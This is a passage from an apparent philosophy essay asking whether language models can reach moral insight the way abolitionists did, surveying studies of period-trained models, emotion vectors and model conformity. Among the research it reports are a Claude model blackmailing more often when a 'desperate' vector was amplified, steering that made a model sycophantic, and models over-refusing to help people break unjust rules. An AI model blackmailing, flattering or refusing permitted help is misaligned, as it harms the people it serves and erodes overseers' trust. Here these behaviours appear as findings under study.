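The most suggestive observation comes from the free conversations, in which participants often pointed out that the model endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that conflicted with that principle. The model's answers therefore contained the starting point for reform, a general principle and an exemption from it, as the Germantown signers' situation had. But it was the participants who noticed the inconsistency, and they had grown up with the reforms in question. A model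 that noticed it unprompted and concluded that the exemption had to be dropped would be doing what Woolman did, but the study did not test for this.

Two other projects have tested their period-bounded models even less on moral questions. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, which can continue a text but not answer questions. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest imitated a demographic study, with made-up statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. Each of these is a single sample from a leading prompt. With neutral prompts, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12 per cent of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of those mentions and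 judged 3 to be prejudiced.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, built a model of Classical Chinese from books that a dating procedure placed before 1840. Liu tested the model's knowledge of events and people but asked it no moral questions. Liu does warn that the model reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

None of these researchers asked a model to reason its way to a reform. Their results show that models reproduce the prejudices of their training text when they continue a passage or give a quick verdict. Most people who grew up in slaveholding societies would also have repeated the prejudices around them if asked for one word and a short reason.

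Even a well-designed test would be limited by how weak the models are. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on ordinary benchmarks. On the harder part of a school science test, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, talkie-1930 scored 35.6 per cent and the paper's own model, with 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, scored 27.9. A modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6. Old-fashioned language and missing knowledge explain only some of that gap. When Yakura and colleagues had talkie-1930 continue its verdicts with the word "because", it tended to repeat the verdict as the reason, and they had to change the wording to stop it. If a model this weak failed to criticise slavery, that would be weak evidence against premise 2's opponents, since it also fails at reasoning that has nothing to do with morals.

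There are small signs that talkie-1930 can go beyond the text it was trained on. Levine and colleagues showed it some examples of Python, a programming language created decades after its training data ends, and gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places. It wrote the decoding function correctly. This only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and all its successful programs were about this simple.

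A success on a moral question would be more informative than a failure, but only if the answer had not reached the model in training, which is hard to guarantee. The talkie-1930 model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models in its post-training, including one that rated its answers. An early version of Luo and colleagues' 1913 model could state that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Without the date, that answer might have looked like moral foresight. The likely source was a series of congressional journals that the library catalogue dated to 1789, when the series began. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are hard to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them.

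A larger model would be a better subject, but old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that now prove open conjectures. The shortage is worse for abolition, because the text would have to predate the Quaker debates or have every trace of them removed. Luo and colleagues' collection starts in 1700, and most of it comes from the nineteenth century, when the argument over slavery was already in print.

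## Feeling, experience and testimony as sources of moral insight

A critic might think that the reformers' insights never came from text, so a larger collection of old text would not answer the objection. On this view, people like Lay and Woolman felt, saw or lived through something that no body of opinion contains, and a model trained on opinion has nothing like it. If so, the parity reply fails, because premise 1 of the circularity objection could be true of the model but false of the reformers.

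Philosophers have suggested that the extra source might be any of several things: sympathy, emotions that a society disapproves of, the experience of being wronged, the ability to notice what matters in a particular situation, or trying out a different way of life. The critic needs a source that actual reformers relied on and that a model cannot draw on, even through what people have written about it.

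### Sympathy against principle

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy from slaveholding Missouri, helps a man called Jim escape slavery. As they get closer to freedom, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him, because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck, and Jim is now talking about stealing his own children from their owner. Huck paddles off to turn him in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has now. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck says it is a white man. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing, and he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong.

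The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's principles and arguments favour handing Jim over, and he has only a feeling against it. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who followed his bad morality over his sympathies and told his SS generals that they had to carry out mass murder in spite of their human reactions to it. Bennett advises keeping principles, because sympathy comes and goes, but checking them against one's sympathies and revising them when the two conflict badly. Sympathy can also be wrong, since a mother who acted on it alone might refuse to hand her sick, frightened child to the doctor.

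Woolman's unease about the bill of sale fits this account, since he felt it while doing what his employer expected of him. But Huck never has a moral insight, because he doesn't conclude that slavery is wrong, or even that he was right to lie. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), defends him by arguing that he responds to a good reason, Jim's humanity, without being able to say what it is. Even if she is right, a reformer must also turn the feeling into a belief that covers other cases, as Woolman did by using arguments. Huck is also fictional, and Twain published the book about twenty years after abolition, when he and most of his readers already knew which of Huck's impulses to trust.

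Bennett's check doesn't obviously require the checker to feel anything. It requires judgments about particular cases that did not come from the principle under examination. Human writing contains many such judgments, many of them made by people who felt pity. A model could notice that these judgments keep conflicting with a principle that the same writers profess. But the most useful judgments may be missing, because a real boy in Huck's position would have had good reason to keep quiet about what he had done.

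### Emotions that a society disapproves of

Alison Jaggar used the term "outlaw emotions" for feelings that conflict with what a society expects. Her examples in *Love and Knowledge* (1989) are a person of colour who is angry at a racist joke when everyone else laughs, and a woman who is uneasy or afraid when men's sexual banter is supposed to flatter her. Someone who has such feelings alone may think she is going mad. When several people discover that they share them, they can begin to ask whether something is wrong with the situation rather than with themselves. Farley's consciousness-raising group did roughly this for Carmita Wood.

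Jaggar claims that these emotions can come before a person is able to state the complaint. She may feel irritable or frightened without knowing why, and work out only later that somebody was coercing her. That would explain how dissent can start when the available opinions don't support it. It also fits the early advocates for animals, since Granger's listeners took his concern for dogs and horses as a sign of madness.

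But many outlaw emotions deserve no trust. Someone who feels disgust at an interracial wedding today also feels something that most of his society condemns. Jaggar answers that an emotion is appropriate if it is typical of a society in which everyone thrives, or helps to bring one about. This is sensible, but people must first judge what thriving is before they can tell which emotions to follow. Writing about emotions in machines, Zare (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that an emotion cannot be accurate in the way a belief can, and that the nearest equivalent, whether it fits the situation, is already a matter of values.

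So an outlaw emotion gives a person a reason to investigate, and the investigation may or may not show that the emotion was justified. A model could start in other ways, such as by searching letters, diaries and court records for people who were distressed by things their neighbours thought normal. It could cover far more lives than any reformer ever heard about, but it would find only what people had written down.

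### Knowledge from being wronged

According to standpoint theory, people at the bottom of a social arrangement can come to understand it better than the people it benefits. Nancy Hartsock, in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), adapted the idea from Marx's view of the working class. A servant has to know the master's moods and habits, while the master can get by knowing little about the servant and has more reason to avoid unpleasant conclusions. Hartsock and others add that people have to achieve this better understanding, usually together, by thinking about what is happening to them and resisting it.

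That qualification fits the history well. Brown's West African princes did not learn from slavery that it was wrong for everyone, but Cugoano did. His experience presumably helped him see that milder reforms would leave the main wrong untouched, but he also needed a general principle.

A person who has been a slave knows what slavery is like and also knows a good deal about how it works, including how a sale is conducted, what owners do when nobody is watching, and how the fear of separation keeps a family obedient. Equiano put his knowledge of how slavery works into a book, but a book may not be able to convey what being a slave is like. In a famous example from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), a scientist called Mary has learned every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room, but she seems to learn something new when she first sees something red.

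A model knows about slavery without having experienced it, as Mary knows about colour without having seen it, but the same was true of Woolman, Benezet and Clarkson. Whatever they failed to grasp about being a slave, it didn't stop them from seeing that slavery was wrong. So the critic can't treat knowing what an experience is like as necessary for moral insight. That knowledge may still affect how much weight a person gives to a wrong, or how quickly they recognise a new one.

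### Seeing what is in front of one

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but common, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. The mother-in-law always behaves perfectly towards her, so nobody else can tell. Murdoch supposes that the young woman has since moved abroad or died, so no new evidence can come in. But the mother-in-law suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see her son's wife as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from Simone Weil for this patient and fair-minded looking. She thought that most moral work consists of it, and that choices come later and are often easy by then.

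Robert Audi defends a more literal claim in *Moral Perception* (2013). He argues that people can perceive that an act is wrong, without having to infer it, by perceiving the features that make it wrong, much as they can see that a man is angry by seeing his red face and clenched fists.

The villagers may have experienced this kind of seeing when a woman remarked that Renée Lindenberg was not a dog. It would also explain why reformers so often describe a moment, like Woolman's at the desk, in which they learned no new fact. But it doesn't explain why most people looked at the same things and didn't see what the reformers saw. Gilbert Harman, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), imagines someone who comes round a corner, finds young people setting fire to a cat, and sees at once that it is wrong. Harman thinks the person's upbringing is enough to explain the reaction. In sixteenth-century Paris,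 crowds gathered to watch cats burn on midsummer bonfires. If perception depends so heavily on training, it will usually confirm what a society already thinks.

Murdoch answers this better than Audi does, because the mother-in-law in her example corrects her own way of seeing. She suspects a particular bias and goes over what she remembers, which doesn't require eyesight. A model can also recheck a description, without jealousy, to see whether "lively" would fit as well as "noisy". Its weakness is that it will supply either description on request. Murdoch's character was trying to be just to someone, and she would not have been equally satisfied if looking again had made her more contemptuous.

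### Trying out a different way of living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave room for "experiments of living", so that people could discover in practice what different ways of life are worth. Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), reads Mill's own youth as one such experiment. His father brought him up on Bentham's principles. At twenty he fell into a depression that those principles could neither explain nor cure, and he concluded that Bentham's view of happiness was too narrow. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover.

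Anderson applies the idea to slavery in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). She argues that people who hold power over others tend to reason in their own favour, so moral argument alone seldom moves them. Petitions, boycotts and slave revolts made the British pay attention. Emancipation in the 1830s then tested both sides' predictions. The massacres that planters had warned of did not happen, but sugar production in Jamaica did fall sharply, largely because many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. Planters and freed families would have disagreed about whether that was a failure, so even this experiment needed somebody to decide which results counted.

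Anderson's account explains why a whole society gave up slavery, and kept to the decision, better than it explains how Lay or Gregory reached their views. Neither had seen an emancipated colony. But some reformers ran smaller trials. Benezet's evening school tested a common belief about Black children, and Gompertz found out whether a person could live in London without meat, milk or carriages.

A language model cannot try out a different way of living, because it has no life of its own. *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025) makes a similar point using John Dewey's theory, in which moral development runs from impulse through habit to character. It finds that the GPT models improved a great deal with human feedback but did not reach the stage of character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness. But people can learn from experiments in living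 that they took no part in, as when members of the British Parliament read reports about Jamaica. A model can also read such reports, and it can propose experiments for people to carry out.

### Whether a reader needs feelings

Each of these sources leaves some written record, so a model may have second-hand access to what the reformers learned directly. Clarkson is the obvious test case, because Benezet's book and other second-hand reports were enough to convince him.

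It is hard to find a step in Clarkson's reasoning that depended on his grief, though a critic will say that lying awake grieving gave him something more than text. He asked only whether the reports were true. Almost everyone he knew would have agreed that it is wrong to kidnap and torture innocent people. Anyone who accepts that principle and believes the reports can draw the conclusion, whether or not it upsets them. The grief probably kept him from dropping the subject once he had won his prize. A model does not need that kind of motive to answer a question, though it may need something like it to raise a question that nobody has asked.

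Two studies tested how well people judge pain or wrongdoing when they lack the relevant feelings. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve people who had been unable to feel pain from birth. They rated the pain in situations described to them much as other people did, and recognised pain in faces about as well. But their ratings were lower and more variable than other people's when they watched videos of injuries in which they could neither see nor hear the victim react. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested prisoners, some of whom lacked feeling for others in the way typical of psychopathy. Those prisoners were about as good as the rest at distinguishing acts that would be wrong whatever the rules said from acts that only break a rule.

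These people could learn from their society what hurts and what is wrong, so the studies concern routine judgments, not exceptional ones. Still, the pain study suggests that a reader who feels no pain may judge well when someone else's words convey it, and badly when the victim cannot speak. If so, a model would probably be more reliable about slavery, which former slaves described in their narratives, than about the treatment of fish.

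Feelings may matter more for judging how much something should count. The schoolmaster knew that caning hurt, but having been caned himself might have helped him see that it hurt too much. People also reveal how bad something is by what they do to avoid it. Lay saw a man in Barbados kill himself to escape another whipping, and even a reader who has never felt a whip, or felt anything at all, can infer something from that about how bad the whippings were.

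In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people know many things they could never verify. For example, they know that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that no leprechaun appeared in their bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution produced general reasoning and a stock of intuitions because these helped people reproduce, and the ability to know such things and do philosophy was a by-product. Developers could plausibly copy whatever made that ability possible, and they would select for clear thinking more directly than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build an AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent.

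The author also considers the worry that an AI might lack some of the faculties involved. It might have to be conscious to understand consciousness, and if it cannot feel pleasure or pain, it might not see why pleasure is desirable and pain is not. One answer is that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. Current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. The other answer is that if moral reflection does require consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do it.

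The appeal to inherited intuitions is a weak reply to the circularity objection. A model that has learned people's verdicts about pain has not necessarily acquired whatever led people to those verdicts, and it will have learned their mistakes just as well. Talkie-1930 picked up the intuitions of its sources, and its output described striking a misbehaving child as justifiable. A reformer needs an intuition that departs from the common one, or a reason to distrust the common one. Bentham's Bulldog partly recognises this, and concedes that careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, without correcting wrong starting points. But consistency would have been a large step towards the kind of reform Woolman argued for, because his opponents' beliefs about innocent children already conflicted with their beliefs about slaves.

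The proposal to build conscious AIs accepts that learning from text might not be enough for moral insight, and disputes only the critic's claim that AI could never have it. The proposal would also mean creating beings that can suffer so that they can tell us what is wrong with suffering, and somebody would have to justify that first.

### What models notice in written cases

Of the five candidate sources, researchers have most directly tested the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, which the philosopher Seth Lazar calls "moral sensitivity." In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar says he once thought only humans could do this, but that the problem now looks basically solved for written cases.

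In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, including Lazar, gave twelve cases from published datasets to six language models and to members of the public. Each had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons and reach a conclusion. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models beat the public at picking out relevant features. The best of them, GPT-4o, had an estimated 58 per cent chance of beating a human answer. The researchers had selected the best human answer to each case, so the comparison did not favour the models.

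For a second experiment, they took twelve stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and surround the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of winning fell to about 41 per cent. The researchers also recruited professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any of the questions. Lazar summarises this work by saying that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying morally relevant features. That goes further than these results, since no philosophers took part in the first experiment and no model did better than the public at this task in the second.

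Newer models appear to handle distraction better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 generated cases. They asked each model to list the relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding an unrelated emotional story, some irrelevant details or an old chat. They converted the lists into vectors and measured how closely these pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, and a very small model included as a check often fell to about that level. However, the distractions changed how many features the models listed.

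Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could score well by giving the same generic answer to everything. The gap between the two sets of scores makes that unlikely, because generic answers would match across unrelated cases too. A more serious limit for the question of reform is that the testers decided which details were irrelevant. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and almost always agreed that they were morally irrelevant. Suppose someone had built the same test in Barbados in 1720. A case about a broken promise between two planters might have mentioned, as background, the slaves who were serving dinner. Lay would have listed the slaves as a morally relevant feature and lost marks for it.

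People and models both write cases to raise a particular issue. Kilov and colleagues describe how the writer keeps the details that matter, leaves out irrelevant ones such as the weather and the furniture, picks verbs like "steal" and "save", and ends on a choice. The reader can safely assume that whatever remains is there for a reason. Lazar estimates that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity, which is the work Murdoch and Audi had in mind.

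With video, the model has to find more of the relevant facts itself. *NoRA* (2026) uses clips filmed from a first-person point of view. Lazar's group annotated 190 clips, but has no human scores for comparison and makes no definite claim about how good the models are. On EgoNormia, an earlier video benchmark, models scored far below people.

Another study shows that models can identify many of the considerations that can matter morally. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention. Earlier tests had scored models' free answers against these checklists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead had the models write their own checklists. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had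 listed. Across eleven models, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. That ratio needs some caution, because GPT-5.4 was one of the judges of which considerations were unique and its own lists had the highest ratio, and a longer list is not necessarily more perceptive.

Small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on simple choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. When the prompt began with a short, unpleasant story unrelated to the choice, the model's average probability of choosing the right action fell by more than 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 often showed no significant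 change. People are also susceptible to this kind of influence (there are experiments on the smell of cinnamon rolls and the noise of lawnmowers). Still, Llama could list most of the philosophers' points, and an irrelevant story could change what it chose.

These results bear on sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment depends on feeling. Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine without feelings would be a counterexample. A sentimentalist could answer that the machine had learned its judgments from beings who do feel, as a colour-blind person can learn from others that strawberries are red. That answer would fail if the machine reached a sound moral judgment that nobody with feelings had already reached. Evidence of such a judgment would therefore matter to both the sentimentalist and the critic of AI, but tests that score models against present human judgment cannot provide it.

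### Emotion-like representations in models

Models may have something like feelings. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the best-known study, in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model read short stories whose characters felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in that activity associated with a particular emotion, such as fear. The vectors differed mainly along a dimension that correlated strongly (0.81) with how pleasant or unpleasant people rate the emotions.

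The vectors also become active when no one has asked about emotions. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, the activity shifted along the pleasant–unpleasant dimension as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous. The vectors affect behaviour too. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed "calm" in a model acting out a company scenario, its rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent, and that the opposite change lowered the rate to zero. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cruder experiment, in which pushing a model towards joy made its writing more joyful and pushing it towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity.

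This structure need not come from post-training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found much the same arrangement in Gemma 2 27B, a model that had only been pretrained. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also found that a human-like organisation of moral categories emerges during pretraining. These findings give some support to the second-hand reply, because they show that a system can recover much of the structure of human feeling from writing alone.

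How much it recovers is less certain. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests a far simpler method, which gives every word a fixed list of numbers and averages them over a story. The averages identified the right emotion out of twelve between 41 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing, even though the writers of the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. Reading an emotion off a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has more than information about individual words. The experiments that change the model's behaviour, such as whether it blackmails someone, are better evidence, because word information alone doesn't produce behaviour.

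None of this establishes that a model feels anything, and the researchers mostly say so. Goldenberg and Gross think even the phrase "functional emotions" claims too much. When people are afraid, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and the change lasts for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors affect what it writes without reorganising its processing in this way, though they infer this from how the network is built and report no measurements. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how a model uses statements about pain and pleasure when choosing, and notes that learned associations between words could explain the whole effect.

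Williams also expects a state that works like pleasure or pain to make the system seek more or less of something. The closest result comes from Ren and colleagues, who gave models a way to end conversations. The models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. But they may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the ratings and the exits. People in pain also act on the pain itself, for example by taking a painkiller, and none of the studies Williams reviews looked for an equivalent.

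Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in a story. Williams argues that a state that works like pain should belong to the one who has it, so these vectors look more like an actor's knowledge of what a character feels. Someone might draw almost the opposite conclusion and take the shared vectors as a sign of sympathy, which also involves treating another person's distress a little like one's own.

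For the comparison with reformers, whether the model feels matters less than whether anything in it can counteract its principles, as Huck's sympathy counteracted his. Strengthening an emotion vector can't show this, because the researcher chooses the direction, which may be a bad one. Strengthening the "loving" vector in Claude, for example, made it more sycophantic. A better experiment would find a case in which a model's trained principles support something cruel and a representation of the victim's distress becomes active without intervention. The researchers would then suppress that representation. If the model became more likely to go along with the cruelty, the representation had been counteracting the principles, whether or not the model felt anything.

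## Dissent among people and conformity in trained models

A model might be able to do everything Woolman did and still almost never do it. Critics who weaken their claim from "cannot" to "is unlikely to" can therefore grant the main point of the parity reply. Most people raised in slaveholding societies accepted slavery all their lives, though nearly all of them could feel pity and follow a short argument. Having the abilities that reform requires, whatever they are, was plainly not enough to make someone a reformer.

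So even if models and people have the same capacity, models may be much less likely to use it. A model might compare well enough with a typical resident of Barbados in 1720, but abolition never depended on typical residents. It began with a few unusual people, and it succeeded because others argued with them, were persuaded and organised.

### One model and a population

Suppose that each person in a colony of 50,000 has one chance in 10,000 of turning against slavery, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 99.3 per cent. Now suppose that a model has the same one chance in 10,000 of coming out of training with that view. If a company runs 50,000 copies of the model, the chance that any copy has the view is still one in 10,000, because either all the copies have it or none do. The colony is therefore far more likely to produce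 a reformer, even though the model is exactly as capable as each colonist.

People influence one another, and Quaker critics of slavery learned a good deal from earlier ones. But they differed in ways that copies of a model don't. Lay had been a sailor before he kept a shop, Benezet's family were refugees, and Woolman happened to be the clerk whose employer wanted a bill of sale for an enslaved woman.

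A model's answers vary between conversations because it usually picks its words partly at random. If one answer in 10,000 condemned slavery, a million conversations would contain about a hundred condemnations. But each would go to a different user, and the next conversation would start again from the usual view. A user who saw a single odd answer would have little reason to think it was anything but a malfunction. Woolman, by contrast, took the same objection from house to house for thirty years.

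Unusual views also have to survive other people's reactions. In Barbados, opponents silenced the Quaker dissenters. In Pennsylvania, the argument continued until 1758, when the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting acted against members who bought and sold slaves. In 1776 it told members who still owned slaves to free them or leave. Lay, whom the Quakers had disowned in 1738, died in 1759. Much of the selection among a model's views happens in post-training, which may remove a strange but correct answer before anyone has argued with it.

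Copying also has an advantage. Quaker opinion took about three generations to change, whereas a company can update a model for all its users in a day. If the updated model had the better view, reform could spread faster than it ever has, but the outcome would depend on one training run.

### How alike the models are

If models from different companies differed as much as people do, together they might supply the missing variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a metaphor about time. Their main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. They compared the answers as vectors and scored their similarity, with 1 as a perfect match.

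When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers exaggerate the problem. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas but the same request typically score about 0.7, and that between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceed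 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

Nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Still, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers the team gathered from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 per cent of a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them.

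In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied moral and practical choices in ten models, five American and five Chinese, and 47 Americans. They used 3,000 situations in which people had asked for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model and each person chose each of ten values, then correlated these profiles. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, and ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

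The contrast is partly an artefact. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while each model answered thousands, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 per cent of the time. Chance therefore made people's profiles look more different than they were. Two models can also have the same totals while disagreeing about particular situations. But these limitations probably don't explain the whole difference. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the people's, so the models had roughly the priorities of an average person, unlike reformers, who are far from average.

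Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the same narrowness in the reasons models give. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as human commenters had given. When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models matched them well. When the commenters were evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, so where people split 50 to 50, a typical model split something like 84 to 16. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned in their reasons, compared with 35.2 per cent for the commenters' ten most common values.

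Pooling the verdicts of several companies' models barely reduced the difference from the commenters. Across all the dilemmas, the average difference was 25 points for the best single models and 22 for the pool.

There is some evidence against conformity in trained models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each developer's models have their own pattern of moral priorities, and that larger models differ more from a human sample. The second finding conflicts with one cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. The first paper's results come from few questions and one online survey, so they can't settle the matter. Even if they are right, half a dozen developers would provide only a few distinct moral patterns from which reformers could emerge.

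### Helping people break bad rules

Many abolitionists broke American federal law by sheltering people who had escaped from slavery. The law had punished this since 1793, with heavier penalties from 1850. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish rules that deserve obedience from those that don't. The researchers had a model write 1,290 short requests for help in breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and came from a legitimate authority. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rule-makers included governments, armies, landlords and families, and one request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. They used automated checks to discard any case in which a reasonable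 person might defend the rule.

The study collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families. In cases involving bad rules, the models failed to help 75.4 per cent of the time, either refusing outright or offering sympathy, general information or a suggestion to use legal channels. They did distinguish somewhat between bad and fair rules, helping in 24.6 per cent of cases with bad rules and 4.2 per cent with fair ones.

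The models differed widely by developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped people evade only 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the bad rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but it also helped people evade 33.5 per cent of the fair ones, so it was mainly more permissive. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished best between the two kinds of rule, though neither did it well.

Some of the refusals had good reasons. An automated check flagged 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar says that the cases involved no prospect of harm, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The researchers suspect, however, that the check flagged too many cases. In the cases it did not flag, the models failed to help 59.6 per cent of the time. A model also can't verify a user's story, while a friend of the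 journalist could. That would justify some caution, but it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini distinguished between cases better than GPT-5.4, which had the same stories.

The models often seemed to recognise that something was wrong with the rule. The model that graded the answers judged that 56.5 per cent of the refusals addressed whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers thought the grader was too generous, so the true figure is probably lower. The cases were also easy, because the researchers kept only obvious injustices. In Fricker's terms they called for routine moral judgment, so a model could get them right without going beyond the moral thinking of its time.

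So some of the conformity arises after the moral judgment, in the choice of how to act on it. If someone in 1851 had asked such a model how to hide a fugitive from the federal marshals, the response would quite possibly have discussed unjust laws and recommended consulting a lawyer, without explaining how to hide the fugitive.

### Asking for taboos

Models are more likely to question a norm when someone asks them to. The LessWrong post on moral taboos reports a test of this on three Claude models and two from OpenAI. The prompt described Casimir Liszinski, whom the Polish authorities executed in 1689 for writing a treatise against the existence of God. It then asked for present-day taboos on discussion that might deserve questioning in the same way, excluding views that any large group openly holds. Each model answered ten times.

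The author sorted the answers into genuine taboos, false positives and repeats, and found that the models often identified genuine taboos. GPT-4o did worst. With an earlier version of the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed it was taboo to say that a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog.

The author notes several limits to this evidence. The scoring was subjective and relied partly on whether the author would feel comfortable posting the forbidden opinion on Twitter. Ten answers per model are too few for a ranking. The models may have memorised lists of taboos, such as one that the psychologist Steven Pinker published in 2006. Models also flatter their users, so they may offer daring ideas to a user who seems to like them. A reader commented that every published example was already familiar from communities that discuss such ideas.

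Listing taboos is also different from working out which of them are mistaken, because a list could include opinions that people condemn for good reasons. Reformers also usually raised the question themselves, with people who didn't want to discuss it. Nobody in Philadelphia had asked Lay what the Quakers were wrong about.

### Whether the conformity can change

Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training rather than a lack of ability. The differences between developers' models support this, because companies probably differ more in how they shape behaviour than in their pretraining data. If post-training causes the conformity, developers could change it.

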